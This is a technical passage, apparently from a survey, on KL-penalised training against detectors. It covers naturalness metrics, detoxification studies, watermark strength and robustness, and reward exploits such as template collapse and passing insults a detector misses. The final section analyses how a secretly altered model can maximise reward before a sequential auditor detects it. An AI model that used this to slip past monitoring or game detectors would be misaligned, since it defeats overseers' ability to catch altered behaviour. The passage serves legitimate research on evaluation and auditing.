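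The penalty works best when the reference model is itself good, because it pulls the policy towards whatever that model does, including its faults. Suppose the reference model is toxic 20% of the time and a perfect detector scores harmless replies 1 and toxic ones 0. At β = 1, no exploit can become more than 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model, but the best policy is still toxic 8.4% of the time. At β = 0.1, the toxic share falls to about one reply in 90,000, but an exploit can become up to 22,000 times as likely. Developers can ease this conflict by improving the reference model first. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on books before any reinforcement learning, so that staying close to it meant writing plausible fiction. Human judges still preferred a policy trained on human comparisons to one trained on a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews in 77% of cases.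 A good reference model could keep the text coherent, but the classifier still rewarded text that would sound positive in a review.

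## What naturalness means and how it is measured

A KL penalty limits a policy's distance from the reference model, but developers use it mainly to keep the policy's text natural, meaning fluent, varied and suited to the prompt. Researchers measure naturalness in several ways, and bad text can score well on any of them.

### Perplexity, in two directions

Wehner and Fritz used perplexity on Wikipedia to check how well the policy still predicts ordinary text. This measure can barely change even when the policy's own writing is severely damaged. Suppose a policy starts writing gibberish in half of its outputs and otherwise behaves as before. Every ordinary text now has half its previous probability, which lowers its log-probability by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however long the text is. For a 200-token text, this raises perplexity by only 0.35%.

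The other use is to compute an outside model's perplexity on the policy's outputs. This catches incoherent text, because unrelated words are hard to predict, but low values are ambiguous. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, explain why with a rearranged form of the previous section's identity for reverse KL, in which an outside model $p$ replaces the reference model. Ignoring text length,

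$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log p(y)] = H(\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p).$$

A policy can therefore lower its perplexity under the outside model just by becoming less varied, which reduces the entropy $H(\pi)$. When Kornhardt and colleagues replaced a growing share of a text sample with copies of a single text, perplexity improved. A KL penalty avoids this problem because it also penalises lost variety.

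Outside models also favour text from models in their own family. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 models of different sizes and had other models score their text. The small GPT-2 gave a perplexity of 21.1 to text from its own fine-tuned version and 24.4 to text from the fine-tuned large GPT-2. OPT-2.7B, a model from Meta, ranked them the other way round, at 24.2 and 17.2. A developer who uses this measure should choose an outside model from a different family than the policy.

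### Variety and distance from human text

Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences each output shares with the others, so a lower value means more variety. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) reports a self-BLEU of 0.31 for human text and 0.28 for text sampled directly from GPT-2 Large. The GPT-2 text was often incoherent, and its poor word choices made it slightly more varied than the human text.

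*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure of the same name that compares the policy's texts with a collection of human texts. It covers two kinds of error. If $P$ is the distribution of human text and $Q$ the policy's, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures the error of writing things that people would not write, and $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ measures the error of failing to write things that they would. Either divergence can be infinite, so MAUVE compares each distribution with a mixture of the two, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$.

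In practice, a language model turns each text into a vector, an algorithm sorts the vectors into clusters, and $P$ and $Q$ become the shares of human and policy texts in each cluster. Each value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 then gives a point

$$\left(e^{-5\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-5\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\right),$$

and the score is the area under the curve through these points. Identical distributions score 1.

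Suppose people write half their replies formally and half casually, while the policy writes only formal ones. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the mixture is 75% formal, the two divergences are 0.29 and 0.14 nats, and the point is (0.24, 0.49). If instead people write only formal replies, and the policy writes half formal replies and half gibberish, the two distributions change places, so the coordinates swap and the area stays the same. MAUVE therefore gives the same score to a policy that leaves out half of what people write and to one that writes gibberish half the time. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) criticises MAUVE for failing to distinguish these two faults, and recommends reporting quality and diversity as separate numbers.

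In its first tests, MAUVE nevertheless agreed closely with people's judgements of how human the text seemed. Across eight combinations of GPT-2 size and sampling method, its rank correlation with those judgements was 0.95, compared with 0.81 for outside perplexity. Replacing the GPT-2 vectors with vectors from RoBERTa, a model that reads text in both directions, hardly changed the ranking of models.

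The choice of embedding model mattered much more when He and colleagues damaged human text by replacing ten consecutive tokens with random ones. With GPT-2 vectors, MAUVE fell from 0.961 to 0.005 when the damage was at the end of the text, but only to 0.949 when it was at the start. The vector comes from the last token, where GPT-2 mostly encodes nearby words. With RoBERTa vectors, damage at the start reduced the score from 0.969 to 0.037. Agreement on ordinary models is therefore weak evidence about the odd outputs that over-optimisation can produce, and detectors have the same difficulty.

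Other studies add to these doubts. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that MAUVE's clusters respond to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several surface changes, so MAUVE might miss a verbal tic. Kornhardt and colleagues found that the score depends on how many texts and clusters are used, and that it had not stabilised even with 5,000 texts. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025), MAUVE and another automatic measure, QText, ranked two text-generation methods in opposite orders on all three datasets. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) reports that both MAUVE and outside perplexity can improve while substantial errors in the distribution remain, and uses them only as secondary checks.

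People sometimes write toxic text, so a policy successfully fine-tuned against a toxicity detector should produce text that differs from ordinary human writing. Its developers need to compare its output with harmless human text, preferably written for the same prompts.

### Human ratings and task success

Human raters notice incoherence easily, but they usually see one or two outputs at a time, so they can't tell when a policy gives everyone the same reply. Holtzman and colleagues therefore used HUSE, a score that combines human ratings of how typical a text is with the model's probability for it. A model scores well only if a classifier given both values often fails to distinguish its text from human text. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step scored 0.19, while sampling from the smallest set of tokens that held 95% of the probability scored 0.97.

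Replacing the raters with a model creates another detector to exploit. He et al. tested UniEval, a model that scores summaries, on a text that only claimed to be a coherent, consistent and relevant summary. The text scored 0.905 on average, compared with 0.864 for the real summaries.

Task success, such as the share of legal questions a model answers correctly, is often the measure closest to what the developer wants. But a correct answer can be badly written, and many uses of a language model have no answer key.

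### Three hard cases

The table shows how each measure would respond to three awkward kinds of output.

| Measure | Repetitive loop | Good text the reference model would rarely write | Fluent text that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's perplexity on ordinary text | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Outside model's perplexity | Looks excellent | Can look poor | Looks normal |
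| Counts of repeated phrases | Looks poor | Looks good | Looks normal |
| MAUVE | Looks poor | Depends on the human texts | Looks normal |
| Human ratings | Look poor | Look good | Look good unless raters check facts |
| Task success | Usually looks poor | Looks good | Looks poor if the task tests the fact |
| Closeness to the reference model | Can look good | Looks poor | Can look good |

Repetitive text is the classic case in which perplexity fails as a measure of naturalness. When Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large always choose the most probable next token, 74% of its texts ended in a loop. The texts had a perplexity of 1.50, against 12.38 for human text, because GPT-2 gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. Meaningless text can also have low perplexity without looping. In a study by He and colleagues, strings of common four-token phrases joined at random had a perplexity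 of 4.5, compared with 25.6 for real Wikipedia paragraphs.

Holtzman and colleagues recommend aiming for the perplexity of human text. This is a better target than the lowest perplexity, but unnatural text can also meet it easily. Pillutla and colleagues began texts with random tokens and chose the rest to steer perplexity towards the human level. The texts came within 0.05 of human perplexity but had a MAUVE score of only 0.06.

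Good writing is often improbable because people tend not to state the obvious. At the perplexities above, GPT-2 Large assigns a 200-token human passage a log-probability of about −503 nats, and a loop of the same length about −81. With GPT-2 Large as the reference model, a policy that always wrote the human passage would have a KL divergence of about 503 nats, and one that always wrote the loop would have about 81. At β = 0.1, the penalties would be about 50.3 and 8.1. Neither policy would be useful, but the penalty is much smaller for the one that writes the worse text.

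False statements are even harder to detect with measures of naturalness. If a policy gets the year of a treaty wrong, its text may differ from a correct version by a single token. The perplexity and MAUVE cluster will be almost the same, and a rater who doesn't know the date won't notice the error, which can be found only by checking the fact itself.

### Closeness to the reference model is a stand-in

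These cases suggest that closeness to the reference model is not the same as naturalness. The reference model from the previous section is toxic 20% of the time. A policy that writes only its harmless replies, in the same proportions as before, has a divergence of ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, and its text is just as natural. A second policy copies the reference model except that 1% of its responses are gibberish, which the reference model writes once in a million times. Its divergence is only 0.08 nats, so it is closer to the reference model than the harmless policy, even though its text is less natural.

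Penalising the distance is still a useful precaution. Developers can estimate the distance from the model's own probabilities at every training step, without human texts or raters, and the penalty discourages some kinds of damage that nobody thought to measure. But a low KL divergence at the end of training is poor evidence that the text is natural.

A KL penalty also preserves the reference model's faults, which can include unnatural writing. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026), nine recent models wrote essays on prompts that school students had also answered. Compared with the students' well-marked essays, all nine models' essays contained more rare word combinations and more often used an object or idea as the subject of a verb that normally needs a person or animal. Comparisons with plainer paraphrases of the models' text showed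 that, in the Olmo family, the preference for rare combinations grew from the base to the chat to the reasoning model.

### The detoxification studies of 2021

Two studies from 2021 examined how lowering a model's toxicity score affects the rest of its language. Neither used reinforcement learning, but all the methods they tested relied on toxicity classifiers or labels.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested three ways to reduce toxicity in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on web text. They filtered the training data with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, rejected toxic outputs with a different classifier, and applied PPLM, which adjusts the model's activations during generation to lower a classifier's toxicity score. For each prompt, they drew 25 continuations and recorded whether Perspective API scored at least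 one above 0.5. Combining all three methods reduced the share of toxic prompts with such a continuation from 0.87 to 0.08, and the share of harmless prompts from 0.44 to 0.01.

Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen and noticed little loss of quality. Their ratings for comprehensibility, grammar and consistency with the prompt were within 4% of the original model's.

Filtering the training data made the models worse at predicting text. With the strictest filter, which kept only 22% of the documents, the model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Filtering increased the loss on text about or by every group, but most for marginalised groups. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412 per token, but the filtered models did worse on sentences about women than on those about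 men. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. Tweets in African-American English were already harder for the model to predict than tweets in White-Aligned English, with losses of 5.53 and 4.77, and filtering widened the gap.

The classifier's high toxicity scores also became less reliable after strong detoxification. Human raters judged most of the outputs with very high scores to be harmless. For the model with the strictest filter, 30% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

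A small gap in loss between groups is weak evidence that a method is fair, although a large gap is good evidence of bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that a filter that accepts every text with probability at least ε can raise the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens by at most $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/n$. A filter that rejected each text about women with probability 0.99 would therefore raise the loss on a 200-token text about a woman by no more than 0.023 nats per token.

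Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four detoxification methods on a medium-sized GPT-2. PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. PPLM includes a term that penalises KL divergence from the original model. This term did not prevent the uneven damage, though Xu and colleagues did not test PPLM without it. With another method, GeDi, they varied the strength of detoxification. The model's perplexity on African-American English rose from about three times its perplexity on White-Aligned English to almost 400 times at the strongest setting.

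Crowdworkers also rated the detoxified models' continuations as worse when the prompt was in African-American English, finding them less fluent and, above all, less likely to stay on topic. These ratings complement those that Welbl and colleagues collected, because an average over all prompts can hide a loss on a few of them.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so classifiers learn to associate the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. A model can then lower its toxicity score by avoiding either one, without its output becoming less toxic.

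A KL penalty does little to stop a model from avoiding a topic, because avoiding it adds little KL divergence. Suppose 2% of the reference model's replies mention a minority harmlessly, and a detector scores them 0.3 higher for toxicity than the rest. At β = 0.1, the best policy writes such replies about a twentieth as often, since $e^{-0.3/0.1} \approx 0.05$. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.02 nats.

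### A single template for every diagram

Reinforcement learning can also remove variety without lowering every quality score. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. The reward was the average of three automatic scores: a syntactic score for following the rules of the notation, a pragmatic score for being simple enough to read, and a semantic score for resembling a correct diagram. An invalid output earned −1 in some runs and 0 in others. The results for Qwen on 105 new descriptions were:

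| | Before reinforcement learning | Invalid output earns −1 | Invalid output earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic score | 0.869 | 0.888 | 0.750 |
| Pragmatic score | 0.807 | 0.923 | 0.964 |
| Semantic score | 0.595 | 0.567 | 0.547 |
| Valid outputs | 78 | 101 | 104 |

Without the penalty, the syntactic score was almost the same for every diagram, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Rombach and colleagues conclude that Qwen had learned to produce one small template regardless of the description. A small diagram is easy to read, so the pragmatic score rose while the other two fell. Anyone who looked only at readability and validity would have preferred this model.

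The template was not the best way to earn reward, since the three scores average 0.754 without the penalty and 0.793 with it. With invalid outputs counted as zero, the average reward on these descriptions rose from 0.56 before training to 0.75 without the penalty and 0.76 with it. Training without the penalty seems to have stopped at a solution that was easy to find, so its use of the template was partly a failure of search.

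Removing the penalty made no significant difference for Llama. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty preserves variety, because different descriptions need different valid diagrams, and that Llama did not need it because its outputs were already reliably valid. But by their own counts, only 36 of Llama's 105 diagrams were valid before reinforcement learning, fewer than Qwen's. They ran each configuration once, and two Llama runs with mathematically identical rewards differed by 0.057 in average syntactic score. The drop of 0.138 for Qwen is larger than that, and removing the penalty also led to a smaller drop when they trained Qwen without prior supervised training, so the effect on Qwen is probably real, though its cause is unclear.

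### A preference for shorter wording

Clark and colleagues also tested how reinforcement learning changes a model's grammar. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. A correct sentence in the right format received a reward of 1, and they subtracted λ for every token, with λ set to 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. They ran each value of λ three times with β = 0 and three times with β = 0.04.

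The events allowed two correct wordings, one usually a token shorter, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". People use both, depending on the context. With β = 0, every length penalty λ above zero made the model leave out "that" in over 98% of correct outputs. With β = 0.04, the preference for the shorter wording still grew with λ, but more gradually.

The formula for the best policy predicts this. If one wording is a token shorter than another, its odds relative to the longer one rise by a factor of $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. At β = 0.04, a model that started with an even split would choose the shorter wording 56% of the time at λ = 0.01 and 92% at λ = 0.1. These figures are only a guide, because Clark and colleagues placed the K3 estimator in the loss. At β = 0, only the length of training limits the change.

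The preference for dropping "that" spread to two constructions outside the training task, "sure (that)" and "so (that)". Clark and colleagues also tested four less closely related choices. Only one changed, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only without the KL term. The KL term slowed the change in the trained wordings and blocked its spread to the possessive, but did not stop the model from dropping "that" in the two untrained constructions.

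Task success did not reflect any of this, because either wording counted as correct under the reward. A person rating single sentences would probably have missed it too, since "the book the professor wrote" is good English. The model's writing was unnatural because it almost always made the same choice, a pattern that shows up only when many sentences are compared. Clark and colleagues did not test whether people found the trained model's sentences harder to read.

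## The trade-off between detector score and naturalness

How much naturalness a model loses in reaching a higher detector score depends on how the developer measures naturalness. KL divergence from the reference model is an imperfect measure, but it lets the developer calculate exactly the smallest loss needed to reach a given score.

### The frontier and its slope

Let $F(k)$ be the highest average detector score that any policy can reach with a KL divergence of at most $k$ nats from the reference model. The curve $F$ is the frontier. If a policy lies below it, some other policy gets a higher score at the same KL divergence.

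The KL coefficient β is the slope of this curve. Let $R_\beta$ and $k_\beta$ be the average score and the divergence of the best policy at a given β. No other policy does better on the penalised objective, so any policy with score $R$ and divergence $k$ satisfies $R - \beta k \le R_\beta - \beta k_\beta$, or

$$R \le R_\beta + \beta\,(k - k_\beta).$$

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope β. It passes through the best policy's point, and the whole frontier lies on or below it, so it is tangent to the frontier there. In the three-output example, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.04 raised the reward by 0.023 and the divergence by 0.35 nats, a slope of about 0.07, between the two values of β.

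How far the policy moves at a given β depends on the shape of the frontier, which is steep at first and then flattens. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that at a KL distance of $k$ nats, the average score can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2k}$ if the scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For scores between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 always suffices, so 0.1 nats can raise the average by at most about 0.22, and doubling that limit requires four times the KL distance. In one extreme case, reported in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024), weakening the KL constraint a hundredfold lowered the AUROC of an AI-text detector only from 0.16 to 0.06, while the model's perplexity rose from 9.5 to 29.8 and its text became nonsense.

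### The least cost of a higher pass rate

Many detectors give a verdict of pass or fail. Suppose the reference model's responses pass with probability $p$, and a developer wants them to pass with probability $q$. The divergence then splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \left[q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right] + q\,K_{\text{pass}} + (1-q)\,K_{\text{fail}}.$$

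The bracket is the KL divergence between two coin flips with probabilities $q$ and $p$ of heads. $K_{\text{pass}}$ measures how far the policy has changed the relative probabilities of the passing responses, and $K_{\text{fail}}$ does the same for the failing ones. Both can be zero, so the bracket is the minimum KL divergence needed to raise the pass rate. The table below gives this minimum for a reference model that passes 20% of the time. The last column gives the β at which the best policy has that pass rate, if the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

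| Pass rate | Least KL (nats) | β |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 1.15 | 0.28 |
| 99% | 1.54 | 0.17 |
| 100% | ln 5 = 1.61 | Limit at 0 |

These distances are small, and they apply to a whole response, whatever its length. Even if only one response in a thousand passes, the model has to move only 6.9 nats to make every response pass, or 0.035 nats per token for a 200-token text.

Of the policies that always pass, the one with the lowest KL divergence from the reference model is the reference model restricted to its passing responses. A developer could produce the same outputs without training by drawing from the reference model until a response passes, which takes five draws on average when the pass rate $p$ is 20%. These outputs are only as good as the reference model's passing responses. Suppose that 20 of every 100 responses pass a politeness detector, of which 15 are polite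 and five are insults that the detector misses. The restricted policy then produces insults a quarter of the time. A policy that writes only the missed insults gets the same score, but its KL divergence is ln 20, or 3.0 nats, which is 1.4 nats more than the restricted policy's.

The formula can also be used to check a finished run. If a policy passes 90% of the time on a prompt but is 6 nats from the reference model, then 4.85 of those nats came from changes that were not needed to reach that pass rate. Some of those changes may be improvements, but they are a good place to look for damage.

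A single β multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, on every prompt, so pass rates still differ between prompts. At β = 0.28 the factor is about 36, which raises a pass rate of 20% to 90% but a pass rate of 1% to only 27%. A developer who lowers β to raise the pass rate on hard prompts also moves the policy further on the easy ones.

### A watermark that favours green tokens

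Watermarking is a case where the whole frontier has a simple formula. In KGW, a common scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list at every step. The model favours green tokens slightly. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens in a text. If half the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of $T$ tokens contains about $T/2$ of them, and the test statistic is

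$$z = \frac{\text{green tokens} - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}.$$

Suppose each green token earns a reward of 1. The best policy under a KL penalty then multiplies the probability of each green token by $e^{1/\beta}$ and rescales. This is the same as adding a constant δ = 1/β to the green tokens' logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs*, prove that adding the same δ to every green token at every position minimises the KL divergence of a text for a required average rise in the probability of green tokens. At this optimum, δ is the rate at which the KL divergence, in nats, increases with green probability.

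If green tokens have total probability γ before watermarking, they afterwards have probability $\gamma' = \gamma e^{\delta}/(1+\gamma(e^{\delta}-1))$. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) gives the cost per token as

$$\mathrm{KL} = \delta\gamma' - \ln\left(1+\gamma(e^{\delta}-1)\right),$$

which is the coin-flip formula with $p = \gamma$ and $q = \gamma'$. It rises with δ towards a ceiling of $-\ln\gamma$. With an even split at every step, 200 tokens give these values:

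| δ | Green tokens | KL per token | KL for the text | Average $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.03 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 22 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.33 | 66 | 10.8 |
| Limit | 100% | 0.69 | 139 | 14.1 |

The threshold for a 1% false positive rate is 2.33, so even δ = 0.5 usually suffices if nobody edits the text.

For small δ, the excess of green tokens grows in proportion to δ, while the KL divergence grows in proportion to δ². The total divergence is then about $z^2/2$, regardless of length. A longer text can therefore carry the same signal with less distortion per token, or a stronger signal with the same distortion per token. The second effect appears in results for MarkTune, Zhao and colleagues' method for training a watermark into a model's weights. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector flagged 41% of 50-token texts, 74% of 100-token texts and 96% of 200-token texts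 from the same model.

In Gumbel-max sampling, a key determines which token the model picks. Its users often call the method distortion-free because averaging over all possible keys reproduces the original probabilities exactly. Cai and colleagues object that a developer uses only one key. With the key fixed, the next token is certain, and they show that the expected divergence per token equals the entropy of the original distribution. For two equally likely tokens that is ln 2, the same as in the last row of the table. Measurements by Zhao and colleagues support this objection. Gumbel-max left the perplexity of Qwen3-4B's text at 4.89, against 4.92 without a watermark, but the rate of repeated three-token sequences rose from 0.04 to 0.18 and MAUVE fell from 0.98 to 0.74, changes that a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed.

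### Why predictable text costs more

The watermark has much less effect when one token is far more likely than the rest. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 99%. If that token is green, the watermark can add at most one percentage point to the green probability. If it is red, δ = 1 raises the green probability only from 1% to 2.7%. The average gain over the two cases is 1.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for an even split. Because $z$ grows with the square root of the length, a text made of such tokens would need to be about 400 times as long to give the same average $z$.

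Raising δ strengthens the signal but can move the model far from its original distribution. Increasing the green probability from 1% to 24% produces a KL divergence of 0.56 nats, five times as much as an increase from 50% to 73%. Nearly a quarter of the time, the model would then pick a token that was very unlikely under its original distribution. Cai and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about the capital of the United Kingdom and one about a favourite colour. The first has one right answer, so a strong watermark may distort that answer or pad it with unnecessary words.

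Other analyses reach the same conclusion. *MorphMark* (2025) finds that the trade-off between watermark strength and text quality depends critically on the total probability of the green tokens. *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (Tsur, Long et al., 2025) derives the best scheme for the worst-case next-token distribution with at least a given min-entropy. Min-entropy is high when no single token is very probable.

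The limit applies to every watermark, whether or not it uses green lists. Suppose a detector may flag any fixed text under at most 1% of possible keys, so that it rarely flags human writing. If a model gives one answer 30% of the time, that answer can be both written and flagged at most 1% of the time, so at least 29% of the model's outputs go undetected. Adding up the probability above 1% for every answer gives the lowest possible miss rate. *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (2026) proves that changing the model's distribution can reduce this miss rate by exactly the total variation distance of the change, which is the amount of probability that moves from some texts to others. Detecting another ten outputs in every hundred therefore requires moving 10% of the model's probability from common answers to rarer ones.

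The δ that a given level of detection requires therefore differs between prompts. Cai and colleagues built an algorithm, DualGA, that adjusts δ during generation. After each token, it compares the rise in green probability with a target, increases δ if the rise fell short and lowers it otherwise. They tested it on Llama-3-8B with a false positive rate of 0.01%:

| Method on web text | TPR | KL per token |
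|---|---|---|
| Fixed δ = 1, half of the vocabulary green | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Fixed δ = 5, half of the vocabulary green | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Fixed δ = 5, 70% of the vocabulary green | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| DualGA, target rise 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| DualGA, target rise 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

At δ = 1, the measured divergence was less than half the 0.11 nats that an even split would give, presumably because many tokens in real text are predictable. On average, DualGA did only slightly better than a well-chosen fixed setting. Its main benefit was that detection levels varied much less between prompts, and it did not need a new search for δ on each model.

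### Surviving ordinary edits

A watermark test is also a pass-or-fail detector, so the formula for the minimum KL divergence applies to it. Raising the rate of positive results from 1% on the reference model's text to 99% on watermarked text requires a divergence of at least 4.5 nats over the whole text. A green-list watermark with an even split needs about 10.5 nats over 200 tokens to do the same, more than twice the minimum.

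The extra distance from the reference model provides a margin of safety against editing. The policy that stays closest to the reference model while still passing the detector mostly writes texts that the reference model would have written anyway and that happen to exceed the threshold of 2.33. Their average $z$ is only about 2.7. Each time an editor replaces a green token with a red one, $z$ falls by 0.14, so two or three replacements would bring a typical text below the threshold. Adding δ to every green logit, by contrast, raises the whole distribution of $z$.

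Ordinary editing removes much more than two or three tokens' worth of signal. In the version of KGW that Zhao and colleagues tested, each green list depends on the four preceding tokens, so changing one token also scrambles the lists for the next four. If an editor replaces 20% of tokens at random, a token keeps its colour only if it and the four before it are unchanged, which has a probability of $0.8^5$, or 33%. The average $z$ from the table above would then fall from 6.5 to 2.1 at δ = 1, which is below the threshold, and from 10.8 to 3.5 at δ = 2, which is still above it.

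Their measurements on Qwen3-4B fit this calculation well. Raising δ from 1 to 2 increased the detection rate only from 96.4% to 99.8% on unedited texts, but from 32.4% to 82.6% after 20% of the words were replaced with synonyms. The stronger watermark also harmed the text more, raising perplexity from 5.51 to 6.65. Cai and colleagues similarly found that watermarks generally survived deletions, insertions and substitutions better at settings with a higher KL divergence.

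A watermark can also gain robustness without more distortion. MarkTune spreads its signal over the whole text instead of tying it to short runs of tokens. Its detector recognised only 55.2% of texts after the 20% substitution. After an automatic paraphrase, it recognised 85.2%, against 37.2% for KGW at δ = 2. The perplexity of MarkTune's texts was only 5.04. The paraphraser changed somewhat fewer tokens in MarkTune's texts than in KGW's (44% against 50%), which may account for part of the difference.

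### Training the watermark into the weights

KGW adds its watermark during text generation, so anyone who runs an open model themselves can switch it off, which is why some methods train the watermark into the weights. *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used the watermark detector as the reward model, added a KL penalty towards the original model, and alternated between updating the detector and the language model. Zhao and colleagues tried watermarking by reinforcement learning as a baseline for MarkTune, but left it out of their comparison because it produced no usable signal under ordinary sampling.

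MarkTune keeps the detector fixed and strengthens the signal from GaussMark's initial noise. Its default regulariser is the cross-entropy on human-written web text, which increases when the model gets worse at predicting that text and does not refer to the starting model. At a 1% false positive rate, the results for Qwen3-4B form a trade-off frontier as the weight of this term changes.

| Training | TPR | Perplexity of outputs | MAUVE |
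|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.010 | 4.92 | 0.98 |
| GaussMark without training | 0.788 | 5.16 | 0.98 |
| MarkTune, no regulariser | 0.992 | 5.88 | 0.89 |
| Human text, weight 0.005 | 0.976 | 5.35 | 0.94 |
| Human text, weight 0.01 | 0.964 | 5.04 | 0.97 |
| Human text, weight 0.05 | 0.902 | 4.97 | 0.97 |
| KL to the starting model, earlier checkpoint | 0.796 | 5.09 | 0.98 |
| KL to the starting model, later checkpoint | 0.940 | 5.46 | 0.94 |

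Removing the regulariser raised the true positive rate (TPR) by less than three percentage points over the default weight of 0.01, and caused most of the loss in text quality. The usual KL penalty gave worse results than regularising on human text. It barely improved on GaussMark at similar text quality, and approached MarkTune's TPR only at a noticeably higher perplexity. Zhao and colleagues explain that a watermark is detectable only because the model has moved away from its starting point, so a penalty on that movement works against the reward.

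This does not contradict the earlier result that β traces the best possible frontier, because that frontier is measured in KL divergence. Zhao and colleagues measured perplexity and MAUVE, which need not worsen as the divergence grows. Training Qwen on the human text without the watermark reward left perplexity at 4.97, slightly worse than before, so the human text alone did not make it a better writer. They calculated perplexity with Qwen3-8B, which belongs to the same family as the policy and probably assigns its text lower perplexity, but this should affect all the rows similarly.

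The human-text regulariser can fail to preserve text quality. When Zhao and colleagues skipped the initial noise and trained the original model directly, with the same regularisation weight of 0.01, the TPR was 0.952, but perplexity rose to 6.21 and the rate of repeated three-token sequences from 0.04 to 0.16. Raising the weight to 0.1 restored the quality but reduced the TPR to 0.812. Minimising cross-entropy on human text is equivalent to minimising a forward KL divergence, which only weakly penalises a model for also producing text that humans would be unlikely to write. This may be why repetition increased.

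In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) consider joint training objectives of this kind hard to tune, and they avoid fine-tuning the language model. They modify only its last layer, so that it favours one of several green lists according to the meaning of the preceding text. On Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, their detector recognised at least 99% of watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate, with a small loss of text quality. Its score is the average log-ratio of the watermarked model's token probabilities to the original model's. The expected score on watermarked text is therefore the watermarked model's distance from the original, measured as KL divergence per token, except that the detector is not given the prompt. The developer must keep the original weights secret, so the method cannot be used for models that are already public.

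### A game that selects β

A frontier shows the detector score and naturalness achieved at each β, but not which β to choose. Developers usually try several values and pick one by judgement. Harris and colleagues propose a rule based on a game between an agent and a monitor. For example, a company that hosts an open model and charges by the token could secretly fine-tune the model to write longer answers. An auditor has the original model, reads the company's responses one at a time, and stops the deployment once there is enough evidence that they come from a different model. The company wants as much total reward as possible before that happens.

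For each response, the auditor calculates the logarithm of its probability under the suspected policy divided by its probability under the original model. The auditor adds these values up and stops when the sum exceeds $\ln(1/\alpha)$. This keeps the chance of ever accusing an honest company below α, however long the audit lasts. Each response from the altered model adds its KL divergence to the sum on average, so detection takes about $\ln(1/\alpha)/\mathrm{KL}$ responses. With α = 0.05, the auditor needs 3.0 nats of evidence, and a policy 0.1 nats from the original lasts about 30 responses. The company's expected total is

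$$\ln(1/\alpha)\times\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]}{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The company therefore chooses the policy with the highest ratio of reward to KL divergence. The game requires the original model to have a negative average reward, because otherwise the company could deploy it unchanged and collect reward forever.

On a graph of the frontier, a policy's ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to its point. The frontier starts below zero, so the steepest such line is tangent to it, and the tangent's slope at any point is the KL coefficient β that produces that policy. The equilibrium coefficient β\* is therefore both the best achievable ratio and the coefficient that produces the policy achieving it. Harris and colleagues call β\* the "shadow price of distinguishability".

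To find it, let $M(\beta) = R_\beta - \beta k_\beta$, the height at which the tangent for a given β crosses the vertical axis. $M$ is positive when β is below β\*, negative when it is above, and zero at β\*. The algorithm is a bisection:

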